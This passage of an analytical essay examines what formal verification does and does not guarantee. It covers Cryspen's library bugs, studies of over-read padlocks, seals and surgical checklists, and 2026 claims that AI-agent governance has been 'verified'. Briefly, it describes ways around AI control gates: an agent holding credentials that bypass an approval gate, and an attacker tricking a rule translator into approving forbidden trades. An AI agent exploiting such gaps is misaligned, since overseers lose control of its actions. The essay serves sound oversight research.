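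Symbolic Software answered by citing three of the four bugs in specifications and proofs. These are hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that nobody can merge a change until all the code has been verified again, at least for the files that the build accepted unchecked. Cryspen did act on other findings. Its security advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs it fixed, and its *Security Policy* commits Cryspen to publishing advisories for all releases with bug fixes from February 2026. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly sides with Kobeissi.

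Kobeissi has a commercial interest in the dispute. The firm he runs, Symbolic Software, sells cryptographic audits and has since released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs. This is a reason for caution about his choice of target and his harsher conclusions, such as that the gap between claims and delivery "is a choice". His interest matters less for the bugs, because the code is public and anyone can check that the specification turns 0 into 104.

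His comparison with Amazon's verified cryptographic library is more useful to other organisations than the argument about blame. He found the same types of failure in both projects, but Amazon managed them better. Amazon states that its proofs cover only parts of the library, runs them automatically after every change and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified for which processors. The laboratory could do all of this for its gate without new mathematics.

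In a follow-up paper, *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examined the tool that translates Cryspen's programs into the language of the proofs. He found that the translated model can differ from the program that runs, so a proof about the model may not hold for the program.

### What the counts say about frequency

In the 2017 study, 11 of the 16 bugs were around the verified core, and in Kobeissi's, nine of the 13 vulnerabilities were in unverified code. Both fractions are about 69%, but the match is probably a coincidence, so it is weak evidence that verified systems in general fail outside their proofs at that rate.

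Both fractions depend on where the researchers looked. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, and warn that they may have missed bugs elsewhere in the trusted base. Kobeissi chose libraries from one developer and searched for failures connected with the boundary. Neither study drew a random sample of verified systems, so we can't use the counts to estimate what share of such systems have serious bugs.

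They also can't show how much safer verification makes a system. Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare their bug counts with those of the unverified systems, which were far larger, had many more users and were examined differently. They mention an earlier study of 11 compilers that found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a verified compiler. That is well below the average of about 30, but the compilers also differ in size and features.

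The studies are much better evidence about what is possible. One lost backup refutes the belief that a verified system can't lose data. Finding no protocol bugs is less conclusive, because a longer search might find one, but the people who searched were good enough to find 16 other bugs.

To estimate how often a valid proof leaves a system unprotected, researchers would need to list verified systems, audit a random sample of them using one method, and do the same for comparable unverified systems. This was hardly feasible when only a handful of verified systems existed, but proofs that take less work to produce could change that. The 123 libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) would be enough to sample from, though the results might not apply to other verified software, because the same AI model wrote all the proofs and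 may have repeated its mistakes.

The laboratory doesn't need an industry-wide rate to find faults in its own gate. Kobeissi's audit method, as Red Sky Alliance describes it, has four steps and requires only a text editor and standard command-line tools:

1. Search the code and build settings for anything that the proofs exclude or that the build accepts unchecked.
2. Compare the specification with the published standard, which for the laboratory is its written release policy.
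3. Confirm that the proof checker actually receives every proof.
4. Compare the organisation's public claims with what its build system does.

These steps would probably expose the skipped proof and the missing rule about authors. They could easily miss the emergency script if an engineer keeps it on her own laptop, so the laboratory should also check who has the password to the download server.

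## How often a verified process is taken for a safe system

Suppose the laboratory fixes its gate and announces, "Our release process is formally verified." A purchasing manager at a bank reads this, concludes that version 7 is safe to use on loan applicants, and cancels her planned tests. The announcement is true, but the proof covers only approvals. She has *over-read* the announcement, meaning she took a proved property of a process as proof that the system it governs is safe.

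"How often does this happen?" is really three questions:

- **Claims:** what share of public claims overstate the proof behind them?
- **Readers:** what share of readers infer more than the claim states?
- **Decisions:** what share of decisions rest on that inference?

The bank's manager took an accurate claim to mean more than it did, and acted on that misreading. More careful advertising might not have stopped her. If the bank tested every model regardless, her mistake would have done little harm.

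Nobody appears to have measured any of these rates for AI governance. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other verified products, web browsers, privacy seals and operating theatres.

### What customers make of "formally verified"

Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, put a green icon next to the password manager features that developers could verify, such as the password generator. They asked ten people what the icon meant. Five mentioned verification, and the other five talked about security in general. Three of the ten thought the whole product was verified.

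With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for that 30% is about 11% to 60%. Carreira and colleagues also recruited the participants through their own contacts, and suspect that their explanation of the icon encouraged people to confuse verification with security. They dropped the explanation from their main survey of 200 people, which found that verification made people more willing to use a password manager, but this finding doesn't show how well people understand verification.

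People may like a quality label and still ignore it when they decide. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. Depending on the group, the adviser was an AI system with no quality label, one that an agency had certified, one with a proof that it considered the customer's preferences, or a certified human. The label had almost no effect on trust or on the amount people invested. Learning that an investment had succeeded or failed affected trust much more.

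This suggests that few ordinary customers base decisions on a proof. But the money was imaginary, and a purchasing manager may take a certificate more seriously because she can keep it on file to justify her choice.

Researchers can also read too much into a proof. Tausch and colleagues give the example of a formula that requires an automated investment adviser to offer every cautious customer a low-risk portfolio. If a solver confirms the formula, they write, the system "can be employed in real world safely". But an adviser that offered every cautious customer a low-risk portfolio with ruinous fees would also satisfy the formula.

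### The browser padlock

The padlock in a browser's address bar means that the connection to a website is secure. It does not mean that the website is honest, and a site that steals passwords can have one. In 2022, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, published Google's survey of 1,880 American users of its Chrome browser. Participants could choose several meanings for the padlock:

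| What people thought the padlock meant | Share |
|---|---|
| Only that the connection is secure | 11% |
| That the connection is secure, and something more | 59% |
| Something else, such as protection from fraudulent sites | 30% |

The last two groups make up the 89% who misunderstood it.

Participants in the survey also looked at a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and indicated whether they would probably continue with an order. The share who would continue was 74% with the padlock and 50% without it, although the shop was otherwise identical. A missing padlock can indicate an insecure connection, so some of that drop is sensible, and it doesn't measure how many purchases depend on a misunderstanding. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also warn that people probably think about the padlock less when they are really shopping.

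The 89% is not a good estimate for AI oversight, because a shopper only glances at an icon, while a bank's auditor can spend an afternoon reading the documentation and asking the laboratory questions. Some auditors also know what a proof assistant does. But the word "verified", like a padlock, suggests a broader guarantee than it gives, and many people who approve a purchase will see only the word.

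### Privacy seals

Certifiers have sold trust seals to websites for decades. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with a privacy seal were more trustworthy than sites without one. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software entered a new email address in each web form, counted the junk mail that followed, and checked downloads for spyware.

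| Popular websites | Sites | Failed SiteAdvisor's tests |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

TRUSTe's seal covered privacy policies. Its rules didn't restrict spyware in downloads or how much email a site sent, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But Edelman argues that users treated seals as general signs of good business.

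He attributes the higher failure rate to adverse selection. Sites with something to hide have the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. BBBOnLine investigated applicants more thoroughly, and its members did better than other sites, though the difference could be due to chance.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant first had to change something. This shows that TRUSTe screened applicants, but not that certified sites were safer than others. Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so repeating the comparison with different data would be useful.

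A proof resists this problem better than a seal does, because Lean doesn't accept false theorems, apart from occasional bugs. But the company chooses which theorem to prove, so a company with a weak product can prove something easy and advertise it with the same word as a competitor that proved something difficult.

### Surgical checklists

Surgery is a closer comparison because the people who keep and read the records are professionals. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist requires the team to confirm details such as the patient's identity at three points during an operation. In an early study at eight hospitals, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after they introduced the checklist. Many health systems then began to track its use.

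Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' records. According to the records, staff completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed them completing 47%. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked others silently. But staff skipped the whole final stage in nine operations (20%), while the records omitted it in only 7%.

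Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, help explain such gaps. They observed 51 operations at a Canadian teaching hospital, where nurses often ticked every box before the operation began. The hospital wanted all charts complete, and a nurse might have to correct an empty box as an error weeks later. The observers rarely saw the final debriefing take place, but the nurses always ticked its boxes.

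Suppose the hospital installed software that blocked each operation until every box was ticked. An engineer could prove that the software worked, but nurses would have even more reason to tick boxes early. The laboratory's gate puts similar pressure on approvers who are holding up a release, and they may approve files without reading them.

High recorded compliance also doesn't guarantee better results for patients. Ontario required hospitals to publish their compliance with the surgical safety checklist from July 2010, and by early 2013 nearly all its large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 216,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. The death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference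 that could be due to chance.

Researchers disagree about the reason. A reply in The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don't* argues that the study was too small to detect a modest benefit and that many teams were probably not using the checklist, whatever their hospitals reported. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues later complained, in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), that few critics considered whether checklists help less than the early studies suggested. Urbach and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so Ontario's policy almost certainly didn't halve deaths. Reliable records of what teams did would have helped settle the argument.

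The laboratory has some advantages over a hospital. Its gate can reject an approval that comes before the risk assessment, which prevents the simplest way of ticking a box early. But hospitals count deaths within 30 days, and nobody has an equally clear measure of the harm a released AI model causes. A gap between the laboratory's records and its results could therefore go unnoticed for longer.

### Five claims from 2026

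Public claims about verified AI governance vary widely in how carefully they describe their proofs. The five examples below aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often companies or researchers overstate their results.

*We formally verified an AI-safety protocol* (EMILIA Protocol, 2026) describes software that requires human approval before an AI agent acts. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, which would check financial agents' actions against formal rules. *AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) presents a draft standard for certifying how companies govern AI agents. The other two are Moon and Varshney's containment proof and Rhodes and Kang's scheme for checking what agents have done.

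| Source | Public wording | What the check covers | Limits it states |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMILIA Protocol | An agent "cannot take an irreversible action without a signed human approval" | A model of the approval process, within set bounds | The software may have bugs, and the proof isn't about the agent |
| Rashie | Firms remain "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations" | Whether each action satisfies rules that an AI model translated from English | A bad translation can let a violation through |
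| Moon and Varshney | "AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment" | Whether the containment layer obeys its policy for every request | Every outside effect must pass through the layer |
| Rhodes and Kang | "Proof of Execution" | Whether a record links an action to its authorisation, enforcement and effect | The guarantee includes error terms for deployment assumptions |
| Hillier | "AI Governance Verified" | Whether the same claims and evidence always produce the same certificate | This consistency concerns the certification, not the AI systems |

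EMILIA Protocol's post is fairly open about the protocol's limits. It says the check "proves the gate around the agent is sound, not that the agent is". However, the promise in the table depends on complete mediation, meaning that every action it covers must go through the gate. An agent that has the password to a bank account could make payments without going through it.

The post is also unclear about what its tools check. One of them, Alloy, searches small examples of a design for violations. It assumes statements labelled *facts* and checks statements labelled *assertions*. As an example of its verification, the post cites a *fact* stating that each completed approval request has exactly one matching signature. Alloy assumes this, although a second tool, TLA+, checks a related property. When three assertions failed during development, the developers fixed the problems and added facts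 that now make the assertions true. This is a reasonable way to work, but someone still has to ensure that the running software enforces each fact.

Rashie's claim is much harder to defend. It describes the last phase of a planned deployment, and the first phase still has to measure how often the translation into Lean goes wrong. Rashie acknowledges that an attacker could trick the translator into treating a forbidden action as a permitted one, in which case Lean would approve it. The proposed safeguard, a sandbox that isolates the software, doesn't help if the action is a trade, because the system sends approved trades to the market.

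Translation can also fail without an attacker. One of Rashie's example rules forbids trades that exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital, and Lean would perfectly enforce whichever meaning of "available" the translation gave it. Suppose an agent splits a large order into eight trades, each worth 9% of the morning's capital. All eight go through if "available" means the morning's total, but the rule blocks the third if it means what remains after earlier trades, because 9% of the morning's capital is about 11% of the 82% that remains.

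Rashie says the system satisfies the American market-access rule, which also requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk. A proof that a trade meets a limit cannot show that the limit was reasonable.

The research papers are more careful. Moon and Varshney's title could lead a hurried reader to think that they had solved AI safety, but they list the parts they trust without proof, including the policy itself. Rhodes and Kang put their deployment assumptions into the formula for the guarantee as named quantities, one of which covers incomplete traces. This is a good habit, because a reader who sees the quantity in the formula will probably ask how large it is. They also show that traces will be complete if no component except the one that carries out actions holds the necessary credentials, so an auditor can check which components hold them.

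Hillier's standard is harder to judge because the July 2026 draft excludes the scoring method. A certifier with very low requirements could therefore award the same undeserved certificate every time.

Interviews have even less room to state conditions. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, de Moura gives the example of proving that an agent can't access data outside its authorised scope, and says that "if it compiles, there are no counterexamples". Lecture notes from MIT warn that the guarantee holds only for the formal statement, which may not be what its author meant.

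Whether a claim is an overstatement can depend on how much of the document one reads. EMILIA's opening promise is too strong, but the rest of the post gives most of its limits. Cryspen's status page, which listed an unchecked file as correct, was worse in this respect.

### What a pass is worth

A purchasing manager who knows exactly what a check covers still has to decide how much a pass should reassure her. Suppose an automatic check tests whether each risk assessment has all its sections, test results and signatures. In this invented example, 70% of assessments are adequate, and the check passes 95% of the adequate ones and 85% of the inadequate ones. Inadequate assessments often pass because a copied report can have every section filled in.

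Out of 1,000 assessments:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Inadequate | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The probability that an assessment is adequate, given that it passed, is:

665 / 920 ≈ 72%

A pass therefore raises the manager's confidence only from 70% to 72%. A failure is more informative. Only 35 of the 80 assessments that fail are adequate, so a failure lowers the manager's confidence to 44%.

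Proving that the software runs the check correctly makes almost no difference to these figures. If a bug had let through 1% of the assessments that should have failed before the proof, removing it would raise the manager's confidence after a pass by less than 0.03 percentage points. The proof matters more if someone might exploit the bug, but even then it can't stop the 85% of inadequate assessments that meet the check's criteria.

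A pass is informative if inadequate assessments rarely get one. If the check still passes 95% of adequate assessments, the results are:

| Share of inadequate assessments that pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|
| 95% | 70% |
| 85% | 72% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 10% | 96% |

In the first row, a pass provides no information, because good and bad assessments are equally likely to pass. Edelman derives the same condition for seals, which should increase trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. In his data, untrustworthy sites were 2.2 times as likely to have TRUSTe's seal, so a well-informed shopper would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it.

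Adding weak checks helps only if they detect different problems. Ten independent checks like the first one would raise confidence to 88% for an assessment that passed them all. But ten checks of the same form are not independent, since a copied report that passes one will probably pass the others. The laboratory would usually gain more from having one expert repeat some of the tests. It could also plant bad assessments, like the fake loan files, and count how many pass its check.

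### A study that would measure the three rates

Researchers could measure all three rates with ordinary methods. *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification* (2021) called for research into users' misconceptions about verified software, but a study of AI oversight should focus on the people who buy, audit and regulate AI systems.

Researchers would list every public claim of formally verified AI governance from one year, including those in company websites, papers and draft standards, then draw 200 at random. Two specialists would independently compare each claim with the theorem and its assumptions. They should judge the headline and the full document separately, since the results may differ. With 200 claims, the margin of error is at most about 7 percentage points.

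The second part would be an experiment with purchasing managers, auditors and regulators, plus some formal-methods specialists for comparison. Each person would read one of three descriptions of the same fictional product:

1. a description that doesn't mention verification
2. the same description with the words "formally verified"
3. the second description with a statement of what the proof covers

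Participants would then mark which of several conclusions follow from the text. Some would follow, such as "no release goes out without two approvals", and others would not, such as "the model won't give dangerous advice". Including conclusions that do follow would help identify readers who distrust everything. If 60% of readers read too much into the second description, the study would need about 175 readers per description to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 45% with the third.

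The questions should also separate trust in the label from trust in the product. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, one participant distinguished trusting AI in general from trusting a label about a model's performance.

To measure decisions, researchers would give each participant ten hours of an auditor's time to divide among several checks. The fictional product would have a fault that the proof doesn't cover, such as a second way to publish a model that bypasses the gate, and one of the checks would find it. If 30% of people skip that check after reading the first description and 50% skip it after reading the second, the claim has caused an extra 20% of readers to miss the fault. People may behave differently at work than in an experiment, so researchers should also examine purchasing records for cases in which a buyer accepted a proof instead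 of a test.

### Stating a proof's scope

The laboratory doesn't have to wait for this study to describe its proof better. Instead of "Our release process is formally verified", it could write:

> Lean has checked a proof that version 3.2 of our release gate permits a release only if that exact file has current approvals from two staff accounts, neither belonging to an author. The proof assumes that each account has one user, that our records are correct, and that nobody can publish a model without going through the gate. We tested these assumptions in March, and the results are on this page. The proof does not show that the approvers read the risk assessment, that the assessment was adequate, or that the model is safe.

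Other organisations can adapt this statement by naming the component and version, the property, the assumptions, the evidence for those assumptions, and the conclusions readers might wrongly draw. The statement should appear next to the claim, because many readers won't open a technical appendix. It also needs a new date and version number whenever the gate changes.

Even a precise statement may reassure people more than it informs them. In Google's survey, participants later saw a panel confirming that the shop's connection was secure. Among those who had been shown no icon and noticed the missing padlock, the share willing to continue rose from 17% to 78%. The panel described the connection accurately but gave no evidence that the shop was honest. The experiment should therefore test whether people who read the laboratory's statement understand the proof better, not just whether they trust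 the product more.
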